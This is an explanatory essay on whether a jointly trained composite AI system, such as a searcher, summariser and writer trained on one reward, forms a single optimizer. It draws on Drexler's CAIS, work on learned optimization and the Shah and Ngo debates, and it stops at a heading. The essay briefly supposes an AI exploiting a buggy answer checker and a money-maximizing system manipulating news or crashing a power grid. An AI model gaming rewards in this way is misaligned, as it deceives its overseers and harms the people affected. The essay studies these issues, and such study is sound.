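# Whether a Jointly Trained Composite AI System Counts as a Single Optimizer

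## What the question asks, and an example system

Many AI systems consist of several parts that pass information to one another. A chatbot that searches the web, for instance, may use one model to write search queries, another to condense the pages that come back and a third to write the reply. This is a composite system, and each part with its own parameters, inputs and outputs is a module. Developers can train each module separately on its own task. In joint training, they train all the modules together and use a single score for the whole system to adjust every module.

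The question is whether a jointly trained composite system counts as one optimizer with one objective, several optimizers, or none. An optimizer is roughly something that itself selects or steers toward some result.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a limited task, with no need for a single general agent that has its own goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) asked when a trained model becomes an optimizer itself, and suggested that keeping systems to narrow tasks, as Drexler proposed, might make this less likely. If jointly training many narrow services on one score turns them into a single agent, much of the safety case for services no longer holds.

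### A searcher, a summariser and a writer

Suppose a company builds a question-answering system with three modules. The searcher reads a question and writes queries for an ordinary search engine. The summariser reads the passages the search engine returns and writes a short note. The writer reads the question and the note and gives the answer.

*CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question that would need all three modules: how many yards did the nephew of Ivory Lee Brown get in his 2004 freshman season? The searcher has to discover that Brown, a retired American football player, is the uncle of Adrian Peterson, and then find a passage about Peterson's first year at Oklahoma. The summariser has to keep the family link and the number and drop everything else. The writer has to answer "1,925 yards". The developers compare this with a reference answer and give the run a reward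 of 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. All three modules are trained on that reward alone, with no separate scores for the queries or the note.

Real systems come close to this. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a query rewriter, a document selector and an answer generator on one shared reward, based on how much the final answer's words overlapped with the correct answer's. They left the search engine fixed and treated it as part of the environment. They also added small penalties, such as half a point when the rewriter produced more than four sub-questions.

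However, their three modules shared one language model, which played each role under a different prompt. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, did the same with a leader, a set of searchers and an answerer, and they point out that an update from any role changes the behaviour of the others. Someone could call such a system one optimizer simply because it is one network. That argument doesn't apply to the searcher, summariser and writer, because each has its own parameters.

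### How one reward reaches three modules

Parameters are the numbers inside a module that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A loss is a score that training pushes down, such as prediction error, and a reward is a score that training pushes up. The usual way to do the pushing is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step downhill, works out the slopes again, and repeats this a very large number of times:

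θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. If training maximizes a reward instead, the sign flips and the steps move in the direction that increases the reward.

In the example, θ includes the parameters of the searcher, the summariser and the writer. So the gradient must include an entry for every parameter in the searcher, even though the searcher is two modules away from the answer that earns the reward. How to compute that entry depends on the links between the modules.

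Some links are differentiable, meaning that a small change in what one module passes on produces a small, calculable change further down the line. Imagine that the summariser hands the writer a list of numbers m instead of a written note. Then the slope of the loss with respect to the summariser's parameters is a product of two slopes that a computer can work out:

∂L/∂θ(summariser) = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂θ(summariser)

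Backpropagation applies the same rule again to carry the signal back to the searcher, if that link is differentiable too. He and colleagues built their system to allow this. They store documents as vectors, and a single next-word-prediction loss trains both the module that encodes the query and the module that writes the answer. Picking the few most relevant documents is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful slope, so they keep the hard choice when the system runs forward and use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The module that compresses the documents is not part of the joint training, because it is trained beforehand and then frozen.

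Ordinary text breaks the chain altogether. A query is a string of separate words, and the search engine offers no slopes. As Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, explain, backpropagation is enough only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters. Elsewhere developers can use the score-function estimator, which goes by the name REINFORCE in reinforcement learning (training by reward):

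∇E[R] = E[R × ∇log p(x)]

R is the reward, E is an average over many runs, x is the module's output and p(x) is the module's probability of producing it. The module chooses at random according to its own probabilities, the rest of the system runs, and training then makes that choice more likely in proportion to the reward.

A toy case shows that the estimator works. Suppose the searcher picks between query A, which always leads to the right answer, and query B, which never does, and that it currently picks A with probability 0.2. If one parameter sets that probability through a logistic curve, the true slope of the expected reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The estimator gives 0.8 on a run that picks A and 0 on a run that picks B. The searcher picks A one time in five, so the estimates average 0.16, which matches the true slope. Individual estimates vary widely, though, and the searcher learns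 nothing from four out of five runs. Schulman and colleagues note that this scatter often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, and a real query involves many more choices than one.

That calculation didn't depend on the inner workings of the search engine, the summariser or the writer, so the method extends easily to the whole system. The probability of a complete run is the searcher's probability for its queries, times the summariser's for its note, times the writer's for its answer, times a factor for the search engine that training can't change. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient splits into three terms, one for each trained module. Each module's update is the gradient of its own log-probability multiplied by R, which is the same for all three.

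This method is simple but crude. If the searcher finds the perfect passage but the writer garbles the figure, the reward is 0. Practical methods usually subtract an average reward first to reduce variance, so a failed run lowers the probability of every action in it, including the good query. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes this problem for a searcher and an answer generator, where a shared reward penalises one for the other's failure. Working out how much each module contributed is called credit assignment. The signal still reaches every module, though it is noisy.

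### Being optimized and being an optimizer

A thing is optimized if some process selected it for how well it scored on some measure. Everything that gradient descent produces is optimized in this sense, but it is not necessarily an optimizer. A lot of the confusion in this area comes from treating the two as the same.

Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to make the point. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and does it well, because a designer considered various shapes and chose one that worked. The cap compares nothing and chooses nothing. It is optimized, and the optimizer was the designer. A satnav, by contrast, is an optimizer. Given a destination, it compares routes and picks the fastest, and if a road closes it picks another. (Engineers also tuned the satnav, so it is optimized as well. A thing can be both.)

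The difference shows up when circumstances change. A cap on the wrong bottle leaks, whereas a satnav in an unfamiliar town still finds a route to the destination. This ability to adapt is useful when the system is pursuing the result people wanted, but it can cause problems when the system is pursuing a different one.

The searcher is optimized for correct final answers, but training may have given it only a bundle of habits, such as "when the question mentions a nephew, look up the uncle first". Or it might have learned a procedure that drafts several queries, predicts what each would bring back and sends the most promising one. The habits are more like the bottle cap, while the procedure is more like the satnav. Both could earn the same reward on the same training questions, so we can't tell from the reward alone which of them training produced.

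### Three things to count

The question "One optimizer or several?" has at least three possible meanings, because the person asking could be counting training processes, trained systems that pursue something, or objectives.

The example has one training process, because a single run of gradient descent adjusts all the parameters. It also has one base objective, the loss or reward that training improves. Both facts follow from how the example is set up, so establishing them doesn't require examining the trained modules.

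In other systems, the number of training processes can differ from the number of base objectives. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System*, describe earlier work in which developers trained each module separately, holding the others fixed, but used the same final-answer score for all of them. That work had several training processes and one base objective. Their own system trains three modules together, but each module's reward combines a score for its own task with a weighted share of the reward for the final answer. It therefore has one training process and, strictly, a different base objective for each module.

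How many trained systems here pursue a goal is an open question. The answer could be zero, if the searcher, summariser and writer only have habits that happen to produce good answers together. It could be one, if the whole steers toward correct answers though no module does so alone, or if the searcher plans while the other two merely process text. It could be three if each module steers toward something, and four if the whole does too.

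The number of objectives is also open if we count those the trained system pursues as well as the one it was trained on. Suppose every question in training had its answer in an encyclopaedia. A searcher that selects encyclopaedia pages would then earn the same reward as one that selects pages containing the answer, but the two would choose different pages for a question about last week's news. The writer, meanwhile, might have come to prefer short answers that look plausible. A single reward for correct final answers is compatible with these possibilities, and also with all three modules selecting for correctness. Inferring that the system has one goal because the developers trained it on one reward therefore assumes the point in dispute.

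### The system in training and the system in use

The phrase "the system" is also ambiguous. During training, it can mean the three modules plus the reference answers, the reward calculation and the gradient descent that adjusts the parameters. This larger system contains an optimizer, since gradient descent searches for parameters that score well. Once the company deploys the product, the parameters stay fixed and there are no reference answers or rewards.

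Hubinger and colleagues note that, as a result, a model's behavior after training no longer depends directly on the base objective. The reward still explains why the searcher has its parameters, much as the designer's intentions explain the shape of the cap. Drexler similarly observes that learning algorithms can produce systems that do not contain those algorithms. He treats developers, the training system and the trained agent as distinct levels with distinct roles. On his account, a reward is a signal that guides training, and it would be a mistake to assume that the trained agent values it.

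What runs during training can differ quite a lot from what runs when someone asks the system a question, so a diagram of the training is a poor guide to the system in use. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later search system by some of the researchers who trained the query rewriter. During training, its answering module produced a provisional answer after every round of search, because the reward for searching and summarising was the improvement from one round to the next. In use, the module runs once, at the end. Sun and colleagues trained their searchers using a frozen teacher model that is not part of the finished system.

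Some developers keep training their products on data from use. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, where a central process learns from the driving of a whole fleet and developers can test each upgrade before they release it. The parameters stay fixed between upgrades, so training and use remain distinct. That distinction would blur for a system that adjusted its own parameters during use. The searcher, summariser and writer do not do this, and the ongoing dispute about them concerns the deployed version.

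### Four answers

On one view, training modules end to end on one score is enough to make them a single agent maximizing one thing. One conjecture extends this claim to any system that can be described as a graph of calculations and random choices. Drexler's report supports the opposite view, that a system of services remains a collection of separate services, because each does a bounded task and nothing forces them to act as one agent. On a third view, which builds on work by Hubinger and colleagues, the answer depends on whether training produced an internal search and where in the system that search runs. On the last view, the searcher, summariser and writer count as one agent if treating them as one predicts their behaviour better than treating them as three.

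## The view that one training objective makes one optimizer

If one run of gradient descent adjusts the searcher, the summariser and the writer on a single reward, it is natural to think of them as one system trained to give correct answers. The argument for this view starts from the update rule, which is the same whether we call the system three modules or one network.

### The same update under either description

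An ordinary neural network is already a chain of parts. Each layer has its own parameters, takes numbers from the layer before it and hands numbers to the layer after it, and hardly anyone would call a fifty-layer network fifty optimizers. Now join two networks end to end, one with parameters φ and the other with parameters ψ, and train both on the same loss:

φ ← φ − α∂L/∂φ

ψ ← ψ − α∂L/∂ψ

If we write both lists of parameters as one long list θ, this is θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), the rule for a single network. The rule doesn't mark where φ ends and ψ begins. A developer could delete the module names, number the layers consecutively and get the same trained parameters.

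This stays true even if we treat the modules as separate learners. Suppose the first module multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies whatever it receives by 0.5. On an input of 1 the system outputs 1, and the right answer is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the chain rule gives a slope of −1 for the first multiplier and −4 for the second. If we instead train the modules separately, the second can compute its slope of −4 from the 2 it received and the 3 it should have produced. The first module has no right answer of its own, so the second has to pass one back. This target is the 2 that the second module received minus the slope of the loss with respect to that number, which is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so the target is 3. The first module produced 2, so its slope is (2 − 3) × 1 = −1, and both slopes match those from joint training.

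*Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) proves the general result that joining any two differentiable modules and then applying gradient descent gives the same learner as applying gradient descent to each module and then joining the resulting learners. The proof assumes a fixed step size and an error function whose slope is invertible. It also needs the rule from the example, by which each learner sends a target back to the one before it.

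The searcher passes on words, which have no gradient, so this theorem doesn't cover it. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014) proves a matching result for learners that choose actions at random. If several learners share one payoff and update at the same time, each following its own gradient, their updates are the same, step for step, as those of one central learner that controls all the actions. This is because the gradient splits into a separate term for each learner.

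Module boundaries still affect what the system can compute. The writer receives only the summariser's note, not the pages behind it, so no setting of the writer's parameters could recover a fact that the summariser left out. Peshkin and colleagues give an example in which the best diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. One controller can produce this diet, but if two controllers independently pick the drink and the food, vodka will sometimes arrive with cereal. Someone who thinks the system is one optimizer can accept all of this, since plenty of single networks also have bottlenecks.

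### Stochastic computation graphs

The most general version of the argument uses the stochastic computation graph, which Schulman and colleagues introduced to describe mixtures of fixed calculations and random choices. The graph consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some nodes are inputs, including the parameters. The rest are either deterministic, with values fixed by their parent nodes, or stochastic, with only their probabilities fixed by their parents. Some deterministic nodes are costs, and the parameters are trained to minimize their expected sum.

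The question-answering system fits this description. The question and the three sets of parameters are inputs, the query, note and answer are stochastic nodes, the search engine is a deterministic node, and the cost is the negative of the reward. If the system searches several times before answering, each round gets its own nodes, so the graph still has no loop.

The gradient gets through the random choices by a short piece of algebra. Let p(x) be the probability that a module outputs x, and let R(x) be the average reward when it does. Then:

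∇E[R] = ∇Σ p(x)R(x) = Σ R(x)∇p(x) = Σ p(x)R(x)∇log p(x) = E[R∇log p(x)]

The sums run over every possible output. The third step uses the identity ∇log p(x) = ∇p(x)/p(x), and the last step rewrites a probability-weighted sum as an average. The result is the score-function estimator, which doesn't require differentiating R, although the module's probabilities must vary smoothly with its parameters. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true gradient.

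For a whole graph, Schulman and colleagues proved that the gradient of the expected total cost C is:

∇E[C] = E[Σ ∇log p(w) × (costs downstream of w) + Σ ∇c]

The first sum covers the random choices w that the parameters influence directly, and the second covers the costs c that the parameters reach through differentiable links alone. The term for each choice includes only the costs downstream of it. The half-point penalty that Chen and colleagues gave their query rewriter for asking too many sub-questions comes before the final answer, so it would drop out of the term for that answer.

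Developers can run the system, record the choices and costs, and build a differentiable function from the log-probabilities of those choices and the recorded costs. Backpropagating through that function gives the gradient estimate, so even a system whose parts exchange plain text reduces to one function and one backward pass. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) points out that this makes learning global, because each update needs a full pass through the graph. It also shows that critics, which are learned predictions of downstream cost, let a module update from part of the graph without changing the total cost that training tries to reduce.

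Researchers now apply this formalism to composite AI systems. *TextResNet* (2026) treats a pipeline of language models and tools as a stochastic computation graph with one global reward, and *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of graph. But the "parameters" in this work are often prompts, which can't be differentiated in the usual way. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, lists substitutes for the gradient, such as having another language model write feedback on how to change each prompt. The derivation above does not extend to those methods, because a written comment isn't an unbiased estimate of a gradient. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation* describes failures of global written feedback that depend on the depth of the pipeline, and replaces that feedback with local learning. The argument from the update rule therefore applies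 only where developers follow the gradient of a shared score.

### A conjecture about networks of services

In a 2019 online discussion of Drexler's report, a commenter called jvmncs used these graphs to question the contrast between a collection of services and a single agent, asking why services couldn't be differentiable with respect to each other.

Imagine that one service provides a language model and several others depend on it: some text classifiers, an auto-correct for keyboards and a translation system. Each of them would work better if it could send its errors back to the language model, so that the shared representation improved for its purposes. The language model is only there to support these other services, so there is every reason to let them. Once they do, the language model's parameters respond to a combined loss such as:

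L = w₁L(classifiers) + w₂L(auto-correct) + w₃L(translation)

Which changes training favours depends on how the two losses are weighted. Suppose a change to the shared representation lowers the translation loss by 3 and raises the auto-correct loss by 2. With equal weights, the change lowers the combined loss, so training favours it. If auto-correct counts double, the change raises the combined loss, so training disfavours it. The combined loss ranks every possible setting of the whole network's parameters, but it is a compromise between the two tasks, set by whoever chose the weights.

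From this, jvmncs conjectured that a network of services is equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent if a stochastic computation graph can describe the network and developers train it end to end by approximate backpropagation. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent that maximizes it picks the action that leads to the highest number on average. If the conjecture is right, services could turn into the single agent that Drexler meant them to replace, without anyone intending to build it.

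jvmncs had doubts about the conjecture, thinking that such graphs might well not describe real service networks usefully, or that the idea would need extending to cover services that create new services and connect them to the network. Still, the possibility suggested a spectrum, with fully modular services at one end, a fully end-to-end network at the other, and networks in between where developers train only some parts together. The document-retrieval system by He and colleagues, which keeps its compressor frozen, belongs in the middle.

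Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had been debating the report with Drexler by email, broadly agreed, especially if one set opacity aside. He said he rarely meant to imply a strict dichotomy. His main concern about the language-model example was that the shared representation would become increasingly specialised to the services that used it, and so harder for people to interpret. The notes in the question-answering system could become harder to interpret for the same reason. If developers train the summariser alone on people's ratings of its notes, it has to write notes that people can read. Under the shared reward, a note in private shorthand scores just as well if the writer can turn it into a correct answer.

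Shah did not address the claim about utility maximization in his reply, but in the same discussion he described one conception of the danger from advanced AI that explains why the claim would matter. In this conception, optimization pressure acts on an integrated system as a whole, much as in end-to-end training, until the entire system uses all its intelligence to pursue a single long-term goal, which it really does maximize. He contrasted this with a planning service connected to a separate service that carries out the plans. The two are not trained together end to end, and their goal depends on what someone asks the planner to do.

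Joint training provides only one part of that picture, the pressure on the system as a whole. A searcher, summariser and writer that answer one question at a time could be under strong pressure of this kind and still have no long-term goal.

### One network or a billion players

The argument from the update rule equally supports counting one network as many optimizers. If training three modules together is the same as training one network, then training one network is the same as training three modules, or any other number. Fong and colleagues list among the consequences of their theorem that we can use the training data for a whole network to create training data for each of its subunits, and then train each subunit separately.

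Hedges (2019) proved in *From open learners to open games* that we can read any sufficiently simple neural network as a game in which, roughly, each parameter belongs to a different player. The gradient update then plays the role of the players' best responses, meaning each player's best choice while the others' choices stay fixed. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) likewise recasts any neural network as a game whose players are its individual units, and uses game theory to study how training converges.

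The same arithmetic therefore supports a count of one, three or several billion agents. We can write a network's training as one line of updates or as a billion-player game, but neither is a good reason to conclude that the network contains that number of agents. The update rule does not depend on module boundaries, so it is a poor tool for deciding whether they matter.

### Being selected for a score and pursuing it

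Even if we treat the system as one thing, the fact that training selected it for its score doesn't establish that it pursues that score. In the score-function update, the reward only sets the size of the step. The searcher never receives the reward as an input and doesn't need to predict it. Training might still produce a system that represents the reward and plans to obtain it, if that were a good way to score well, but the update rule doesn't guarantee this.

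The definition of a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target* can make the difference precise. A reward optimizer is an agent that gets lots of reward and, when forced to choose, reliably picks reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Because the definition is about choices, an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. The essay covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, the method that text-based links between modules call for.

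Suppose the program that checks answers has a bug and accepts any answer ending in a semicolon. Given a choice between a wrong answer ending in a semicolon and a right answer the checker would reject, a reward optimizer would choose the wrong one. If the bug never came up in training, a system that tries to pass the checker and a system that tries to be correct would have earned identical rewards, so gradient descent would not have favored either. If the system did come across the bug during training, gradient descent would have reinforced the trick. The description "trained end to end on one reward" doesn't specify which of these happened.

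The inference does hold for some systems. A discussion of *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* mentions AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and favours those that lead to high scores. Systems like the Go program AlphaGo combine tree search with learned rules of thumb. Such systems use the score while they run. Developers could add something similar to the example by having the writer draft twenty answers, using a model of the reward to grade them and sending out the best. The finished system would then select for predicted reward every time someone used it, but the grading step would be the reason, and the same would happen if the developers had trained every module separately.

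Another problem is that gradient descent may stop well short of the best possible parameters. Peshkin and colleagues guarantee only a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. Developers also stop training when the budget runs out. So we can't assume that the trained system does what a perfect maximizer of the reward would do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent could maximize them exactly with a reasonable amount of computation.

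A system can have a goal even if it falls short of the optimum. A mediocre chess program, for example, still has the goal of winning. We can tell this from its play rather than from its training objective, because its moves keep serving that goal in positions it has never encountered.

### Some utility function is always available

The conjecture has a more basic flaw in the words "some utility-maximizing agent", because we can always find such an agent, whatever the system does. For any system, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the action the system would take after a given history and 0 to every other action. The system maximizes this function.

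Shah himself had made this argument in 2018, against the idea that theorems about rational choice show intelligent machines must have goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats it with the example of a creature that just twitches, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that even an "agent" that does nothing qualifies.

This makes the conjecture trivially true, because it holds whether or not a system was trained end to end. The question-answering system was already equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent before training began, when its parameters were random and its answers were gibberish. It would also be equivalent to one if three companies had trained the three modules independently.

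The same problem arises in mathematical definitions of agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) observes that every ordinary variable in a causal model counts as a best-responding agent if its utility function can be a constant, since every choice is then equally good. Describing a variable this way leads to no false predictions, but to no substantive ones either.

A defender of the conjecture might reply that nobody worries about a machine whose only goal is to do whatever it does. Training on outcomes favours systems that bring those outcomes about, so a reward for correct answers would soon eliminate a searcher that maximized its output of gibberish. AI Impacts, replying to Shah, holds that the arguments for coherent choice still imply some pressure toward goal-directed behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly suggests that competition may favour agents that fit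 the model of a maximizer well, even if no one designed them that way.

### What is left of the view

That reply is fair, but it amounts to a different conjecture, which specifies the utility function in advance. Under this conjecture, a jointly trained system behaves as if it maximized something close to its training reward, even on questions unlike those in training, and modules trained separately on their own tasks don't add up to such a system. This is an improvement because these claims could turn out to be false. At present nobody can derive them from a description of the training. *Math for AI safety* lists a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training pipeline among the advances researchers still want.

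The weaker idea that joint training ties parts together also has some support. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a burrito shop where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps. If bad meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change how the second cook works and leave the other two alone. To test whether a learning algorithm can do this, Chang and colleagues ask whether knowing the update to one part helps predict the update to another, given a full record of the run and the parts as they were before it. If it does, the parts can't change independently.

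They proved that every policy-gradient method fails the test, while certain methods that learn from one step to the next pass it if the sequence of decisions never returns to an earlier point. In a small experiment where the new task differed from the old one only in the last of three steps, a method that passes the test adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a popular policy-gradient method. The parts in this work are functions that bid for single actions. They are much smaller than a searcher or a writer, so the result applies only loosely to systems made of those larger parts. The result is also partly evidence against the view, because both methods learned the same tasks for the same rewards. The difference between them therefore came from the learning algorithm, and having one objective was not enough to produce it.

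The shared reward explains why the modules would come to fit one another. The summariser keeps the family link between Brown and Peterson because the writer needs it. If the modules were trained separately, it would keep that link partly by luck. The shared reward is therefore a good reason to expect coordinated behaviour on questions like the ones in training, and it makes pursuit of a common goal more likely. But three modules with well-matched habits could fit together just as well without a common goal, so evidence that the system is one optimizer has to come from the trained system itself.

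## The view that a system of services remains many

Drexler starts from the tasks AI systems do and how developers combine the systems, and considers training objectives later. In Shah's summary, a service is any AI system that does a limited job with limited time and resources. A translation system is a service even if it knows more history and geophysics than any person, because its work ends when the translation is finished. Drexler thinks a large enough collection of services could do everything people want from a general agent, including building new services, without being a general agent itself. He calls such a collection Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

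### Rational parts without a rational whole

Drexler argues that a system made of rational agents need not behave like one big rational agent. People who worry about advanced AI often assume that it will, but he calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". He accepts that each service may be rational in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function. But he denies that the result carries over to a group, because there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one, and game theory shows that rational agents can end up with one outcome when they would all prefer another.

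Suppose two companies run search services on the same overloaded database, and each service can send either a few queries or many. If both send a few, each scores 3. If both send many, the database slows down and each scores 1. If only one sends many, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Sending many is better for a service whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so two services that each maximize their own score both send many and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A single agent that chose for both services and cared about both scores would never choose this.

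Conflict between services can also be useful. Drexler imagines one service proposing actions and another criticising them, which helps the customer because the two don't cooperate. His more fundamental objection to treating several agents as one is that it leaves out the customer's choice between consulting one agent and consulting its competitor.

Drexler's boldest claim is that a system of rational agents need not maximize any utility function. Taken literally, this can't be right, because some utility function fits any system, which is also why jvmncs's conjecture was trivial. Drexler knows that such functions are easy to find, since he points out that even trivial agents pass the test for rationality. He says more carefully that competing services cannot "usefully" be regarded as a single agent. That claim is about which description helps us understand and predict the system, and it could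 be true of some collections of services but not others.

When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, a commenter objected that some groups of agents do behave like a utility maximizer, so he would have to show that services in particular don't. The objection is fair, because saying that a group "need not" behave this way allows that some groups do.

Drexler concedes in the report that developers could combine services into a unitary agent, and that selection pressures might produce one that nobody intended. His argument shows that a system of capable parts can stay plural, but not which systems do.

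### Pressure toward a bounded task

Drexler argues that strong optimization tends to make AI systems safer when their tasks are bounded, even though it is often distrusted in AI safety because a system that pushes hard toward a slightly wrong goal could do a lot of damage. His reason is that making a system very good at one job rules out others. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, and an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a car.

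The argument depends on costs. We can write a service's score as:

J = R − λC

Here R is how well the service does its task, C is the computing resources it uses plus any unwanted side effects, and λ is how heavily the developers weight C. An ability survives strong optimization only if it adds more to R than to λC. Route planning adds nothing to a translation and takes up capacity, so optimization removes it. Knowledge of geophysics might stay, because some texts are about earthquakes. Drexler adds that the weight on computing resources needn't match their market price, so developers could set it high to shape the system. Scheming also raises C, because a long, strange plan takes computation, and if the objective ends with the task, the plan's later effects add nothing to R.

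In emails to Shah after the report came out, Drexler said that many people had got into the habit of seeing flexible optimization itself as the problem. Shah agreed that current training constrains behaviour in the way Drexler described. However, he thought that humans were capable of a different sort of optimization, which lets them quickly do well in a new domain, and that the classic worries about AI agents were about this sort.

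The question-answering system shows how much depends on whether the reward penalizes waste. Apart from a half-point penalty that Chen and colleagues applied for too many sub-questions, its reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. An unused ability therefore doesn't lower the reward, and there is little pressure in training to remove it. The penalty does discourage waste, but only of one kind.

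Joint training also changes what counts as off-task. If the developers score the summariser on its notes alone, working out the final answer is off-task. Under the shared reward, a summariser that works out the answer and includes it in the note may raise the score, so the ability becomes worth keeping. Drexler's pressure would still keep the whole system to answering questions, but individual modules could do work beyond what their names suggest.

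### End-to-end training inside a service

Drexler accepts that end-to-end training produces black boxes whose internal parts don't line up with tasks a person would recognise, which looks like a problem for his view. He replies that the method is powerful but limited in scope, and that a general system has to do many tasks with different inputs, outputs and standards of success. Such a system might have to hold a witty conversation and also drive a car, and it is unclear what single objective would train it to do both well.

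Drexler thinks it makes more sense to train focused abilities in depth and then combine them. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A separate model of how people behave, trained on many settings, could give the driving system knowledge that would be hard to learn from roads alone. He writes that such components can be "distinct, yet deeply integrated".

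Drexler's account of reinforcement learning supports the same view. Researchers who trained agents on several Atari games couldn't simply add up the scores, because points in one game aren't worth the same as points in another. They had to adjust the rewards during training to keep them useful as learning signals. Training also pools the experience of many copies running in parallel, and some of those copies take actions that lower their own reward but help the system learn. Drexler concludes that reward in these systems isn't something that any one agent accumulates. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train components that aren't agents, such as the part of a vision network that controls where the network looks.

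Shah didn't think this answered the main worry. In his summary of Drexler, he noted that people typically worry about agents that learn or plan while in use, and that even an ordinary trained system could do this if it had an external memory and its own planning process. Drexler's distinction between the learning algorithm and its product would still hold, but the product would be doing some of the things that made the learning algorithm look dangerous.

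Drexler doesn't claim that the distinction guarantees safety. He gives the example of a system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He also says that levels developers keep apart can collapse into one another.

### The argument with Shah about integration

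The two men's disagreement is clearest in their emails. Drexler said that people who expect end-to-end training to produce broad abilities are generalising from narrow systems, in which services form chains. He expected broadly capable systems to look more like networks that are much wider than they are deep. Organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning have little to do with one another, so direct links between them should be sparse. He attributed this sparsity to the tasks themselves, not to the limits of human minds.

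Shah argued that for any particular task, given enough computing power, data and model size, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services. His main evidence was that computer vision, language processing and robotics had made large gains when researchers replaced modular designs with end-to-end learning. He mentioned academics who bring ideas from one field into another and make contributions that specialists had missed. He also pointed out that our intuitive understanding of other people is far better than anything psychologists have written down, despite their enormous effort.

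Humans solve large tasks in a structured way, but Shah suspected that this was because we lack the brain size and data to do anything else. He admitted that he didn't know how to argue for this. He also conceded that the structured system would generalise better to situations unlike its training. This is quite a big concession, because coping with such situations is much of what people want from a general system.

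A commenter on Drexler suggested testing the disagreement by training two networks on different tasks, connecting their internal layers and measuring how large the weights on the connections become. If a network that plays Mario computes something useful for translating Greek, the translation network should learn to use it. The test would show whether the tasks share useful processing, but not whether the networks had come to share a goal, because the translation network could use the other network's processing without adopting the goal of winning the game.

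By 2021 Shah had refined his view. He now thought that each task has some level of data, model capacity and computing power above which the integrated approach does better on questions like those in training, and that this level is higher for harder tasks. At any given time, structured systems would do the hardest tasks. Integrated systems would later take over those tasks, while people found harder ones for structured systems. He expected this to continue until AI was slightly beyond human level. On this account, both men could be right about different tasks.

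Drexler conceded in the emails that the ways for services to work together included communication through opaque lists of numbers and joint fine-tuning (extra training together) of systems that often perform the same tasks. So he never thought that services had to be trained separately. Shah replied that the more developers integrate services in this way, the harder it becomes to know what information a service lacks or to notice when it is doing something malicious.

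Shah also distinguished two questions: whether AI systems will be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals. He disagreed with Drexler about the first. On the second, he thought it reasonable to predict that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and wouldn't search broadly for long-term plans, but he still worried about optimizers that might arise inside them.

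### Parts with a known task

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, raised a dilemma in *Comments on CAIS*. It is hard to ensure that a very powerful service is safe by itself, but it is also hard to combine weak services into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module of a general AI does, though he didn't deny that such an AI might have modules. He said that writing his comments meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, updating it as he wrote and drawing on all sorts of background knowledge. He couldn't see how to divide that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. If people can't understand the best division of labour, systems that learn it for themselves will have an advantage.

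*Comments on CAIS* argues that Drexler's model needs each service to do a specific known task. Otherwise we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways. This is a good test for jointly trained modules. The summariser starts out with the known task of condensing web pages. Suppose that after long joint training, its notes are strings that only the writer module can use. The summariser is still a module, because it has its own parameters, inputs and outputs. But "condenses web pages" is no longer a good description of what it does, so it has become more like a lobe of the brain.

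Ngo also worried about whatever combines the services. An overseer that assigns work to other services would need broad knowledge of the world, and it might need very long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals, it could use the other services to achieve them. The system would then contain a powerful agent even if every service beneath the overseer were bounded. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services as well, and they would then disagree again about whether such a design could compete.

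### Foundation models

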